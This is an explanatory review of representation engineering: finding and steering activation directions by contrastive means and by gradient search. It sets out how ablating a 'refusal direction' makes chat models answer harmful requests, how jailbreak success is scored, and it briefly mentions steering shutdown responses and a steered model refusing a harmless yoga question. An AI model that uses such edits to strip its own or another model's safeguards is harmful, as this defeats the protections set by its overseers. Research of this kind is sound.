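# Gradient-based search for directions that control language model behaviour

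## Directions in activation space and how to intervene on them

Representation engineering is a family of methods for changing a language model's behaviour by editing its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, without retraining it or changing its prompt. Most of these edits use a direction, which is a unit vector in activation space. Researchers usually find a direction by comparing the model's activations on two sets of text that differ in the relevant concept. They can also use gradient descent to search for the direction that best produces the desired change in output. The two approaches can find different directions for the same behaviour, and these differences bear on whether a model contains parts that someone could alter separately.

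### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, typically a list of several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector it holds for one token at one layer is an activation. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, a layer does not replace the activation it receives. It adds to it, in two steps:

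x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + Attn(x₁, …, xᵢ)

xᵢ (at the next layer) = x̃ᵢ + MLP(x̃ᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the activation for token i. The attention step, Attn, brings in information from that token and the ones before it. The MLP, a small feed-forward network, then processes each token separately. Both steps add their outputs to xᵢ, and this running total is the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the total into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

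Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so what an early layer writes stays there for later layers to read unless one of them cancels it. Editing the stream partway through the model therefore affects the later layers as if the earlier layers had written something else.

### Concepts as directions

The first hint that directions in activation space can have a meaning people recognise came from word vectors, where the offset between "king" and "queen" roughly matches the offset between "man" and "woman". The linear representation hypothesis generalises this to the idea that models represent concepts as directions, so that an activation is approximately a sum of concept directions, each scaled by how strongly the concept is present. A model may need to represent more concepts than it has dimensions. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) summarises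 the superposition hypothesis, which is that networks then pack concepts into almost perpendicular directions, with some interference between them.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) separates a strong form of the hypothesis, that all the features a network uses are directions, from a weak form, that some are. The strong form is false. Language models place the days of the week on a circle, for instance. The weak form is nearly impossible to refute, because any counterexample can be counted among the features it doesn't cover. A feature can also seem nonlinear until researchers describe it differently, and the survey's best illustration is a model trained on games of Othello. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property off the activations, told black stones from white with only 62–75% accuracy. When trained instead to tell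 the current player's stones from the opponent's, they reached 99%. The model did represent the board linearly, but by player rather than by colour, which researchers had tried first.

Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linearity is only testable for a stated model, layer, feature and dataset. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) likewise treats the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses. Lee and colleagues also distinguish between a feature having formed, meaning that a probe can read it from the activations, and the model using it, meaning that later computation depends on it. The literature often conflates the two. A probe can only support the claim that a feature has formed, so testing whether the model uses it takes an intervention. An intervention can succeed even if the general hypothesis is false, because it only needs one direction in one model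 to affect the output.

*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) describes the field under that name and contrasts it with mechanistic interpretability, which explains a network from the bottom up, through neurons and the circuits that connect them. Representation engineering instead studies representations, which are patterns of activity across many neurons. The paper divides the work into reading (locating the representation of a concept such as honesty) and control (changing that representation to change the model's behaviour). A later survey, *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), presents reading and control as successive steps.

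Zou and colleagues warn that what works for reading may not work for control, so it matters which one a method starts with. Contrastive methods start with reading and then test whether the directions they find also work for control, whereas gradient search starts with control. One contrastive method is difference in means, which subtracts the average activation on one set of texts from the average on another. Gradient search is the older of the two approaches, at least under the name "steering vector". Subramani (2026), in *Harnessing the Latent Space*, recounts how a 2019 project optimised a vector until it made an otherwise unchanged model produce a chosen sentence, and how a 2022 follow-up coined the term. The term now covers any fixed vector added to activations to change behaviour.

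### Adding and removing a direction

Two operations do most of the work. Take an activation x and a direction r of length 1. Activation addition pushes x along r by an amount α:

x′ = x + αr

Directional ablation removes whatever x already has along r:

x′ = x − r(rᵀx)

The quantity rᵀx is the component of x along r. It is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries.

Real activations are too long to write out, so this example uses three numbers. Let x = (1, 3, 2) and r = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The component of x along r is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 + 0 × 2 = 3. Adding 5r means adding (3, 4, 0). Ablating r means subtracting 3r, which is (1.8, 2.4, 0). The last two columns of the table show the components along two other directions, s = (0, 1, 0) and t = (0, 0, 1), which might represent other concepts.

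| | Activation | Component along r | Component along s | Component along t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | (1, 3, 2) | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| After adding 5r | (4, 7, 2) | 8 | 7 | 2 |
| After ablating r | (−0.8, 0.6, 2) | 0 | 0.6 | 2 |

Adding a fixed multiple of r shifts every activation by the same amount, while the change from ablating r depends on the activation's component along r. For example, the activation (4, −3, 1) has no component along r, so ablation leaves it unchanged, but adding 5r shifts it to (7, 1, 1).

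Both operations also changed the component along s, which was not their target, because s and r have a cosine similarity of 0.8. Cosine similarity measures how far two vectors point the same way. It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. A push of 5 along r therefore moves the component along s by 5 × 0.8 = 4. The direction t is orthogonal to r (their cosine similarity is 0), so its component stays at 2 throughout. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) uses the same arithmetic to explain why some directions are easier to steer with than others. In most of the models tested, a direction with many close neighbours needed a smaller push to raise the refusal rate, presumably because the push moved the neighbours too. In a real model's activation space, which has thousands of dimensions, two directions picked at random are already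 close to orthogonal, so a cosine near 0 is weak evidence that two concepts are unrelated.

Gradient descent can find a direction by repeatedly adjusting it to lower a loss, a number that measures how far the output is from what the experimenter wants. Each step changes the direction in the way that reduces the loss fastest, while the model's weights stay frozen. Cross-entropy is a loss for making a model produce a given text. It averages the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to each token of that text, which is about 0.7 for a token with probability 0.5 and about 4.6 for one with probability 0.01. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another and is 0 only when they are identical, so it is a natural penalty for changing outputs that should stay the same.

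### Sufficiency and necessity

Activation addition tests whether a direction is sufficient for a behaviour by adding it where it was absent and checking whether the behaviour appears. Directional ablation tests whether the direction is necessary by removing it and checking whether the behaviour stops. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) ran both tests on 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters and concluded that in each model a single direction was both necessary and sufficient for refusing requests.

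Ablation and steering experiments do not fully establish that a direction is necessary or sufficient for a behaviour. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style account of deep learning theory, says that ablation suggests necessity on the inputs tested, and steering suggests sufficiency in a particular context. A large enough push can move activations outside the range they reach on ordinary text, where a behaviour may arise in a different way than it normally does. Zou and colleagues use a stricter test of sufficiency, which they call a recovery experiment. The researcher first removes the concept completely, then reintroduces only the candidate activity and measures how much of the behaviour returns. By that standard, adding a direction to an intact model shows that it has a causal effect but not that it is sufficient by itself, since everything else that might contribute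 is still in place.

Ablation can understate or overstate a direction's role. If two directions carry the same signal, removing one changes little, so it can seem to have no effect. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the personas that chat models adopt, gives this as its reason for preferring addition, which still works when several features serve the same function.

Intervening on a direction overstates its role when the edit simply damages the model, so the usual safeguard is a control. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), which looks for a direction that tracks whether an answer is correct, repeats its steering with random directions. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), which studies models that give up correct answers, also ablates a direction that had failed an earlier validation check. If ablating this control direction had also changed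 behaviour, the effect would have come from disturbing the model in general.

Ablation can overshoot because it sets the component along r to 0, on the assumption that 0 means "concept absent". If ordinary harmless text has a component of about 2, ablation moves the activation past its normal value. *Centered Ablation* (2026) reports an argument of this kind about refusal, that it is an affine function of the activations (a linear function plus a constant offset). If so, some of the damage that follows an ablation may come from the choice of zero, and that damage would not be evidence that the direction is wrong.

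### Refusal as a test case

Refusal has become the standard behaviour for these experiments. Chat models get extra training to help with ordinary requests and decline harmful ones, and nearly all of them show this behaviour. Researchers can test a direction's effect on refusal by ablating it while the model reads harmful requests and by adding it while the model reads harmless ones. They report the effect of ablation as an attack success rate (ASR), which scores how far the model answers harmful requests under the intervention and so measures the direction's causal influence.

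The score depends heavily on who or what assigns it. Phrase matching, the method that takes the least compute, counts a response as a refusal if it contains a stock phrase such as an apology. Arditi and colleagues used it but did not rely on it alone, because it does not measure whether a response is coherent or harmful. They added a second score from Llama Guard 2, a model fine-tuned to detect harmful content.

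Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, measured how bad the problem is. They collected human ratings, from 0 to 1, of 1,361 responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get past a refusal. Phrase matching overrated the responses by 0.48 on average. Its ranking of the 17 jailbreaks even correlated negatively with the human ranking (−0.39). Many responses contained no refusal and no usable answer either. Their own judge, StrongREJECT, builds this in:

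score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 0 or 1, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. Refusals and vague nonsense both score 0. A small model fine-tuned to reproduce these scores came within 0.03 of the human average and ranked the jailbreaks much as people did (rank correlation 0.90). Phrase matching and scoring by these criteria still give very different results. For one type of attack, *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports a success rate of 96.0% from phrase matching and 2.7% from a judge model that followed the StrongREJECT criteria.

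Phrase matching also misses refusals that use none of the stock phrases. When Khan and colleagues checked it on 160 responses from steered models, 97.9% of the responses it flagged were real refusals, but it caught only 57.5% of the refusals present. At the strongest steering, its agreement with an independent judge fell to 50% because the model had collapsed into repetitive text, which contains none of the stock phrases. This bias is fairly benign on harmless requests, where counting broken output as non-refusal tends to understate how well a direction induces refusal. On harmful requests, where the aim is to suppress refusal, phrase matching counts gibberish as a success. This is a good reason to use phrase matching for harmless prompts and a judge model for harmful ones, as *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) does. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger,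 Elstner and colleagues, 2025), whose search for refusal directions is the most developed example of gradient-based search, makes the same split and uses the fine-tuned StrongREJECT judge for harmful prompts.

Judge models can also be unreliable. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four of them with human labels, using a set of 6,642 labelled responses to attacks, and found them on average only slightly better than chance. The sample was hard because it contained only responses that the fine-tuned StrongREJECT judge had already marked as harmful, so it had few plain refusals, which are easy to judge. The attacks all used prompts or repeated sampling, and none edited activations. Still, the human labellers considered a substantial share of the responses the StrongREJECT judge had marked as harmful to be harmless, and Wollschläger and colleagues used this same judge for their ASR figures.

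Some newer judges have a separate label for broken text. The judge in *Genesis Steering* (2026) sorts responses into refusal, compliance, off-topic and gibberish, and only compliance counts as a success. It agreed with an established classifier on 94.9% of 45,200 responses. Agreement was high partly because the classifier labelled only 11.5% of the responses harmful. A judge that never reported compliance would have agreed with it 88.5% of the time.

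Comparing ASRs from different papers is therefore not very informative. Comparing two directions on the same model, with the same requests and the same judge, is much more reliable, provided that both degrade the model's language about equally.

### Two questions about modularity

Modularity is the degree to which a part serving one function can be changed without changing others. Experiments on directions are relevant to modularity in two ways that are easy to confuse.

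An intervention may or may not be able to change one behaviour without disturbing others. Wollschläger and colleagues include this requirement in their definition of a refusal direction and call it "surgical ablation". Removing the direction should stop the model from refusing harmful requests without changing its behaviour on harmless ones. Experiments can test this by checking for side effects.

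A behaviour may come from one mechanism or from several. Wollschläger and colleagues argue that refusal comes from several. They base this on directions that each control refusal but barely affect one another, and on concept cones, which are regions of activation space in which every direction controls refusal.

Whether a single ablation removes a behaviour and whether it leaves other behaviours intact are separate questions. A behaviour might depend on one mechanism that many other behaviours also need, in which case one ablation would remove it but damage the others. Or it might have several mechanisms that serve no other behaviour, in which case no single ablation would remove it, though each would leave other behaviours intact. Reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, seem closer to the second case in that their refusals depend on more than one mechanism. *Beyond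 a Single Direction* (2026) finds that these refusals depend jointly on the residual stream and the written reasoning, and that the written reasoning partly counteracts a change made to the activations alone.

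## Finding directions by contrasting examples

Difference in means (DIM) is the simplest contrastive method, and *Selective Steering* (2026) calls it the most established way to build a steering vector. It requires no gradients, and each text only needs to be labelled as belonging to one of the two contrasting sets.

### Computing a difference in means

The first step is to choose two sets of text, D₊ and D₋, that differ in the concept and in as little else as possible. The researcher then runs the model on every text and records one activation from each, always at the same layer and token position. The last token is a common choice, since its activation can draw on the whole text. The DIM vector is the difference between the two averages:

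r = (1/|D₊|) Σ x(p) − (1/|D₋|) Σ x(q)

The first sum runs over the texts p in D₊ and the second over the texts q in D₋. |D₊| is the number of texts in D₊, and x(p) is the activation for text p. Dividing r by its length gives a direction. If the texts come in matched pairs, r is also the average of the differences within pairs, as in this example with activations of only two numbers:

| Pair | With the concept | Without it | Difference |
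|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, 5) | (1, 2) | (4, 3) |
| 2 | (6, 2) | (2, 5) | (4, −3) |
| 3 | (4, 2) | (0, 1) | (4, 1) |
| 4 | (7, 3) | (3, 4) | (4, −1) |
| Average | (5.5, 3) | (1.5, 3) | (4, 0) |

The second number rises in two pairs and falls in the other two, so its changes cancel in the average. Using many examples helps because accidental differences between individual texts tend to cancel in the same way, leaving the consistent differences between the two sets.

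Sometimes no natural counterexamples exist. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes a common workaround of using the whole dataset as D₋ and subtracting its average.

Every layer gives a different vector, and the formula can't be used to predict which will work best, so researchers compute them all and test each on held-out examples. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) found in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* that the best layer for the 7-billion-parameter model was layer 13 of 32 or one close to it. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, repeated the search on four models. The best layers were between about 35% and 52% of the way through three of them, but between 63% and 70% of the way through Qwen2.5 7B, so a layer that works in one model may be a poor choice in another.

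The layer that scores best out of several dozen may have done so partly by chance, so its effect needs to be measured on examples that weren't used to choose it. Panickssery and colleagues used the same 50 held-out questions to choose the layer and to measure the effect. Raj used separate questions, and the chosen vectors moved the probability of the intended answer by an average of 0.125 on the selection questions and 0.124 on new ones. Chance in the selection therefore seems to be a small problem, at least for multiple-choice questions.

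### One pair, many pairs and principal components

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) introduced activation addition in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, using vectors made from a single pair of prompts. They ran a model on "Love" and on "Hate", subtracted one set of activations from the other, and added a multiple of the result while the model processed other text. When added at the best layer, a vector made from the word "weddings" and a blank prompt raised the share of GPT-2-XL's completions that mentioned weddings from about 2% to over 90%.

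A vector computed from a single pair of prompts contains every difference between them, relevant or not. Contrastive activation addition (Panickssery et al.) averages over hundreds of pairs so that irrelevant differences tend to cancel. The two prompts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question and differ only in the final letter, A or B. One letter selects the answer that shows the behaviour, and the other selects the opposite answer. The method records the activation at the final letter. Since everything before it is identical, the two sets of prompts cannot differ in topic or style.

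The two examples in each pair differ in their answer letter, A or B. Panickssery and colleagues found that activations always cluster by letter, while clusters that match the behaviour don't appear until about a third of the way through the layers. If the answer showing the behaviour were usually A, the mean difference would partly be the difference between A and B. Using A and B equally often for that answer removes this from the average.

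The method shifted most of the seven behaviours tested. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, the average probability of the hallucinated answer was 0.54 without the vector, 0.78 with it added and 0.42 with it subtracted. Sycophancy hardly changed, and adding its vector slightly lowered the score, from 0.63 to 0.60, instead of raising it.

Zou and colleagues proposed taking the first principal component of the pairwise differences instead of their mean. The first principal component of a set of vectors is the direction along which they vary most, which can be quite different from the direction they share. In the table above, the first number of every difference is 4, so only the second number varies. The first principal component is therefore (0, 1), at a right angle to the mean difference.

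### When the mean difference is the right vector

*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) starts from an ideal case in which adding one vector, v*, to any negative example's activation gives the activation of its positive partner. Every difference within a pair then equals v*, and so does their mean. Because the differences have no variance, their first principal component is undefined.

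Real pairs do not all differ by the same vector, so Im and Li also ask which single vector comes closest. They measure closeness by the average squared distance that remains after adding v to the negative activation h₋:

L(v) = E‖h₊ − h₋ − v‖²

For any distribution of pairs with finite means, the mean difference, v = E[h₊ − h₋], minimises the expected squared error between h₋ + v and h₊. Even this best single vector can still fit badly when the pairs differ in many directions. The loss also counts every dimension equally, whether or not later layers use it. Gradient search optimises the output, and the vector that best maps one set of activations onto the other may not be the one that changes the output most.

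Im and Li then compared the methods on seven behaviours in Llama 2 7B, using the same layer throughout and tuning each vector's strength on separate data. For three of the seven, the table gives the average probability, in percent, of the answer that matches the behaviour. The classifier column uses the weights of a linear classifier trained to distinguish the two sets of activations.

| Behaviour | Mean difference | Principal component of differences | Classifier |
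|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 87.5 | 64.5 | 79.2 |
| Corrigibility | 85.7 | 64.3 | 79.5 |
| Self-awareness | 64.9 | 36.2 | 40.3 |

The mean difference ranked first on all seven behaviours. In free-form answers, it still beat the principal component on all seven, but the classifier's vector did better than it on three.

How badly principal components do depends on which average, if any, is subtracted first. Im and Li's explanation assumes that the method subtracts the mean of the data, leaving only the variation around it. If nothing is subtracted, the same calculation on the four differences in the earlier table gives (1, 0), which is the DIM direction. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, tested a version that subtracts the average of the negative activations from each positive one, so the shift between the sets still affects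 the result. On Gemma 2 9B, this version scored 78.4 out of 100 for steering towards emotions, slightly below DIM's 78.9.

Adding the mean difference can also make a behaviour less likely when the model already favours it, an effect that isn't visible in the averages. On questions where the unsteered model already preferred the behaviour's answer, Im and Li found that adding the vector lowered that answer's probability by 34 points for refusal and 53 for survival instinct. The vector minimises the error of moving negative examples to where the positive ones are, but it shifts examples that are already positive by the same amount. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) makes a related criticism, that adding a fixed vector doesn't account for how much of the behaviour is already present.

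### One direction for refusal

In the best-known result from a contrastive method, Arditi and colleagues claimed that a single direction mediates refusal. They studied 13 chat models from five families, the smallest with 1.8 billion parameters. For each model, they computed DIM vectors from harmful and harmless instructions at every layer and at several token positions. They then used held-out instructions to pick the vector that best controlled refusal while changing little else. Because they chose among the candidates by their effect on the model's behaviour, the procedure already included a small search based on outputs.

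The unedited models refused nearly all of the 100 harmful test instructions. With the direction ablated, they refused far less often and gave unsafe answers. The models normally answered the 100 harmless test instructions. Adding the DIM vector at its full length, enough to move the average harmless activation to the average harmful one, made them begin to refuse. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying the information could be dangerous.

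Arditi and colleagues call their work an existence proof. They say that their method for extracting the direction relies on several heuristics and is probably not optimal, and that the finding may not hold for larger or proprietary models. Wollschläger and colleagues, among others, have since disputed that a single direction controls refusal, and some studies report different directions for different kinds of refusal. The original experiment could not have ruled this out, because DIM gives one vector per layer and position, and showing that one of these vectors works does not show that no other direction does.

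### Predicting which vectors will be unreliable

A vector can work on average and fail on many individual inputs. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* found that the effect varies widely between inputs, and that for some concepts spurious biases account for a substantial part of it. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for the cause in the activations used to compute the vector. The study tested Llama 2 7B on 36 multiple-choice datasets, each about a different behaviour. Steering made the intended answer less likely for about a third of all test questions, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets.

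Two properties of the training activations predicted how well a vector would work. Braun calls the first directional agreement. It is the average cosine similarity between each pair's difference and the mean difference, and it is about 0.89 for the four pairs in the earlier table. The second is how well the positive and negative activations separate along the steering vector:

d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √((s₊² + s₋²)/2)

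Here m₊ and m₋ are the average components of the two sets along the vector, and s₊² and s₋² are the variances. A gap of 4 between the averages gives a d′ of 4 if each set has a standard deviation of 1, but only 1 if the standard deviation is 4. Steering had larger effects on behaviours with high agreement and high d′, and it moved answers the wrong way on fewer questions. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when no single direction represents the behaviour well.

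The link between agreement and effect size is partly arithmetic. Differences that point in different directions partly cancel when averaged, which shortens the vector. Braun added each vector at its natural length, so behaviours with low agreement also got a weaker push. A weaker push does not obviously explain why more questions moved the wrong way, so that finding is more convincing.

Agreement between the differences may also be a result of steerability rather than its cause. Braun tried seven ways of writing the training prompts. Adding instructions or worked examples made the differences agree much more, yet no prompt type steered clearly better than the others. The resulting vectors often pointed in very different directions, with cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, but they tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours. This suggests reliability depends more on how the model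 represents a behaviour than on the wording of the examples.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the tests to six newer models and 38 datasets. Their best predictor of steerability was a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the mean difference divided by the total variance within the two sets. The correlation was between 0.69 and 0.82, depending on the model. They also built artificial activations around a known true direction. In these, the ratio closely tracked how near the mean difference was to the true direction (rank correlation 0.91), which supports the idea that steering fails when the mean difference is far from the right direction. Bhattarai and Alhanai note that the evidence from real models is only correlational. It also comes entirely from multiple-choice questions.

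### Differences that do not produce the behaviour

The main limit of contrastive methods is that some of the difference they find between two sets of text may play no role in producing the behaviour. More data does not remove an irrelevant difference that is consistent across examples, because only inconsistent differences cancel out.

Xenos and colleagues created the problem deliberately by taking ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark, and drawing about 90% of the examples from a single topic. They used a variant of DIM that subtracts the average over all the concept classes. Its score, which combines expression of the concept with fluency and relevance, fell by 46%, from 0.565 to 0.306. The steering vector's cosine similarity with the topic direction was 0.85, so it had become mostly a topic vector. Removing the topic component brought the score back to 0.583, which shows that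 this component only did harm. Contrastive vectors can also have side effects on safety. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) reports a trade-off between control and safety.

The usual reply is that the contrast only proposes a direction, and that interventions on held-out examples then test whether it has a causal effect. Raj's experiments are a good example. Across 109 combinations of model, behaviour and strength, the learned vectors raised the probability of the intended answer by 0.124 on average on fresh questions. Three kinds of control direction had almost no effect:

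- random directions with the same length;
- vectors computed after randomly swapping the positive and negative example in each pair;
- random directions scaled to disturb the model's output on unrelated prompts by the same amount.

These controls make it very unlikely that the effect comes from disturbing the model in general. They do less to rule out that it comes from an accidental difference between the two sets, because swapping examples at random removes that difference along with the intended one. Raj notes that the results do not show that a direction is the only mechanism behind the behaviour.

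A held-out test can also share the flaw of the training data. Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, studied a small Llama model that had to say whether one statement followed from another or contradicted it. The model never answered "contradiction". They subtracted the average activation for wrong answers from the average for right ones and added the resulting vector on the contradiction problems only. Accuracy on those problems rose from 0% to 100%. But when they added the same vector on problems the model already solved, where the correct answer was not "contradiction", accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4% because the model now answered "contradiction" there too. The correct answer to the original problems was always "contradiction", so testing on more problems of that kind could not have shown whether the vector helped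 the model recognise contradictions or just made it give that answer.

Raj's vectors had a milder version of this problem when the format changed from multiple choice to free text. Sycophancy still rose and fell as intended. Refusal fell when Raj subtracted its vector but did not rise above its normal level when Raj added it. Hallucination rose slightly whether Raj added or subtracted its vector.

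A contaminated direction is less likely to pass a test by ablation than a test by addition. Suppose a behaviour depends on the component along u = (1, 0), but the contrast gives r = (0.8, 0.6). Adding r still increases the component along u, and adding a larger multiple of r can increase it as much as needed. Ablating r from the activation (5, 0) gives (1.8, −2.4), which keeps 36% of the component along u, and ablating r again removes nothing more. In general, the fraction left is 1 − c², where c is the cosine similarity between the two directions. If refusal works at all like this, the success of ablation in Arditi and colleagues' experiments is better evidence that their direction is close to one the model uses than the success of addition is.

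## Finding directions by gradient descent

In gradient search, the researcher picks the texts the model should produce and adjusts a vector until those texts become probable.

### Vectors that reproduce a sentence

The earliest work only asked whether such vectors exist. Subramani, Bowman and Cho (2019), in *Can Unconditional Language Models Recover Arbitrary Sentences?*, trained recurrent language models on news text and then froze them. A recurrent model reads one token at a time and carries a hidden state from each token to the next. They added a vector z to that state at every step and chose the z that made a given sentence x₁, …, x_T as probable as possible:

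z* = argmax_z Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, z)

Maximising this sum is the same as minimising the cross-entropy loss. As a test of z, the model generated text with z in place, and this text was compared with the original sentence. On 100 sentences from outside the training data, the largest model got 99% of the tokens right when z had 4,096 numbers, as many as the model's whole hidden state. It got 75% right with 2,048 numbers and 12.5% with 128.

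The result depended on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into steps. Adam, a standard choice, failed almost completely. It scored at most 1 out of 100 on BLEU, which measures how much two texts share the same word sequences. Nonlinear conjugate gradient, a slower method, found the vectors that Adam had missed. A failed gradient search is therefore weak evidence that no suitable vector exists.

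Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, moved the method to a transformer, the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2. They used the same objective with a vector of 768 numbers, and this time Adam worked. The place where they added the vector made a large difference:

| Where the vector was added | Recovery (BLEU, out of 100) |
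|---|---|
| Embeddings, before the first layer, at every token | 34.0 |
| Layer 6 of 12, at every token | 100.0 |
| Layer 6 of 12, at the first token only | 99.8 |
| Just before the output, at every token | 6.7 |

They attribute the result in the last row to the model doing little processing after that point. A fixed vector needs later layers to produce a different word at each position.

The search was also robust to its starting point. For 63 of 64 sentences from books, each of the eight random starts led to a vector that reproduced the sentence, and the eight vectors lay close together. Their average also reproduced the sentence almost perfectly (BLEU 99.4).

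It is less clear how much these vectors reveal about the model. At 16-bit precision, 768 numbers take up 1,536 bytes, while Subramani and colleagues estimate that a 128-word text takes up about 896, so the vector has enough room to store the text outright. Both papers tested for this with random tokens, which were harder to recover than real sentences. The vectors therefore rely partly on what the model has learned about language. But Subramani points out in the 2026 retrospective that the recurrent model could reproduce even random sequences of up to 28 tokens nearly perfectly, so an optimised vector can force an output that the model would almost never produce by itself.

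The GPT-2 researchers also used vectors from many sentences to change the sentiment of a review. They averaged the vectors for 100 positive restaurant reviews, subtracted the average for 100 negative ones, and added multiples of the result to the vectors of other reviews. A large enough multiple turned "the desserts were very bland" into "the desserts were very tasty". This method already combined the two approaches, since it computed a difference in means on optimised vectors instead of activations.

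### An objective for a behaviour

A direction for a behaviour has to work across many inputs, whereas a vector for one sentence only has to fit one text. Ideally, the direction should both induce and remove the behaviour. Wollschläger and colleagues' Refusal Direction Optimization (RDO) expresses these requirements as a loss with three terms. They used it for refusal, but it applies to any behaviour for which a researcher can supply example texts.

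The method needs a set A of inputs on which the behaviour is normally absent and a set B on which it normally occurs. For refusal, A contains harmless requests and B harmful ones. The three terms are:

- **L_add**: add αr while the model reads inputs from A, and take the cross-entropy against texts that show the behaviour.
- **L_abl**: ablate r while the model reads inputs from B, and take the cross-entropy against texts that do not show it.
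- **L_keep**: ablate r while the model reads inputs from A, and take the KL divergence between the unedited and edited models' next-token probabilities.

The total is a weighted sum:

L(r) = w₁L_add + w₂L_abl + w₃L_keep

The terms correspond to two properties that Wollschläger and colleagues require of a refusal direction. The first, which they call monotonic scaling, is that the probability of refusal should rise steadily with α. L_add only tests this at one value of α, so the loss encourages the property without guaranteeing it. Subtracting the trained directions reduced refusal even though no term of the loss involves subtraction, which is some evidence that the property holds more widely. It must eventually fail, because a large enough α makes the model's output incoherent.

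The other property is surgical ablation. L_abl covers its requirement for harmful requests, and L_keep covers its requirement for harmless ones. Without L_keep, a direction that also changed the answers to harmless requests could have just as low a loss.

A direction that induces a behaviour when added does not always remove it when ablated, so the addition term cannot replace the ablation term. Wollschläger and colleagues tested this on Llama 3 8B by varying the weights of the two terms. Ablating the trained direction gave an ASR above 80% across a wide range of weights, but only about 20% when they trained with the addition term and without the ablation term. The direction trained that way could induce refusal, but refusal mostly did not depend on it.

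### One update

The search starts from a random direction and repeats the same steps until the loss stops falling:

1. Draw a small batch of inputs from A and B.
2. Run the frozen model on them with αr added, with r ablated, and with no edit.
3. Compute the three losses from the model's next-token probabilities and add them up.
4. Work backwards through the network to get the gradient ∇L, which gives the rate at which the loss changes with each number in r.
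5. Move r a small step against the gradient, r ← r − η∇L, where η sets the size of the step.
6. Divide r by its length, so that it is again a unit vector.

The last step stops r from growing, which keeps the strength of the push separate from its direction. Otherwise, the search might lower the loss just by pushing harder. Wollschläger and colleagues also extend this loop to search for cones of directions, or for directions that do not affect one another.

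### An example with two numbers

Suppose that each activation vector has two numbers. The average vector is (1, 2) on texts without the behaviour and (4, 6) on texts with it. The means differ by (3, 4), a vector of length 5, so DIM gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). Now suppose that the behaviour depends only on the first number. The second number differs consistently between the two sets, perhaps because it tracks their topic.

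A push of length 1 along the DIM direction raises the first number, and therefore the output, by 0.6. The best direction, (1, 0), raises the output by 1. More data would not help DIM, because the irrelevant difference in the second number is consistent, and the loss that Im and Li analyse counts both numbers equally.

Gradient search can discount it. Let the loss be minus the amount by which a unit push moves the output, which here is minus the first number of r. The gradient is then (−1, 0) everywhere. Starting from the DIM direction with η = 0.5, the updates go as follows:

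| Update | After the gradient step | After dividing by the length | Output moved by a unit push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | (0.60, 0.80) | 0.60 |
| 1 | (1.10, 0.80) | (0.81, 0.59) | 0.81 |
| 2 | (1.31, 0.59) | (0.91, 0.41) | 0.91 |
| 3 | (1.41, 0.41) | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.96 |

Each gradient step increases only the first number, and dividing by the length then shrinks both. The second number therefore shrinks at every update, and the direction approaches (1, 0). A unit push along the DIM direction moves the second number by 0.8, so if some other behaviour depends on that number, the new direction will also have fewer side effects.

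Because the output in this example is linear, a single gradient would have been enough to give the answer. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) uses a similar shortcut to study a small model's choice between the answers KEEP and STOP in shutdown scenarios. It takes the gradient of the difference between the two answers' scores with respect to the activation, averages this over the training scenarios and scales the result to length 1. In a real network the gradient changes as the activation moves, so a gradient measured at the starting point is only reliable for small pushes. RDO avoids this by measuring the loss with the full push in place.

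### The opposite risk

DIM can include differences that don't affect the output. Gradient search can instead choose a direction along which natural activations never vary. Moving activations along such a direction may change the output, but the direction can't explain why the model behaves differently on different texts.

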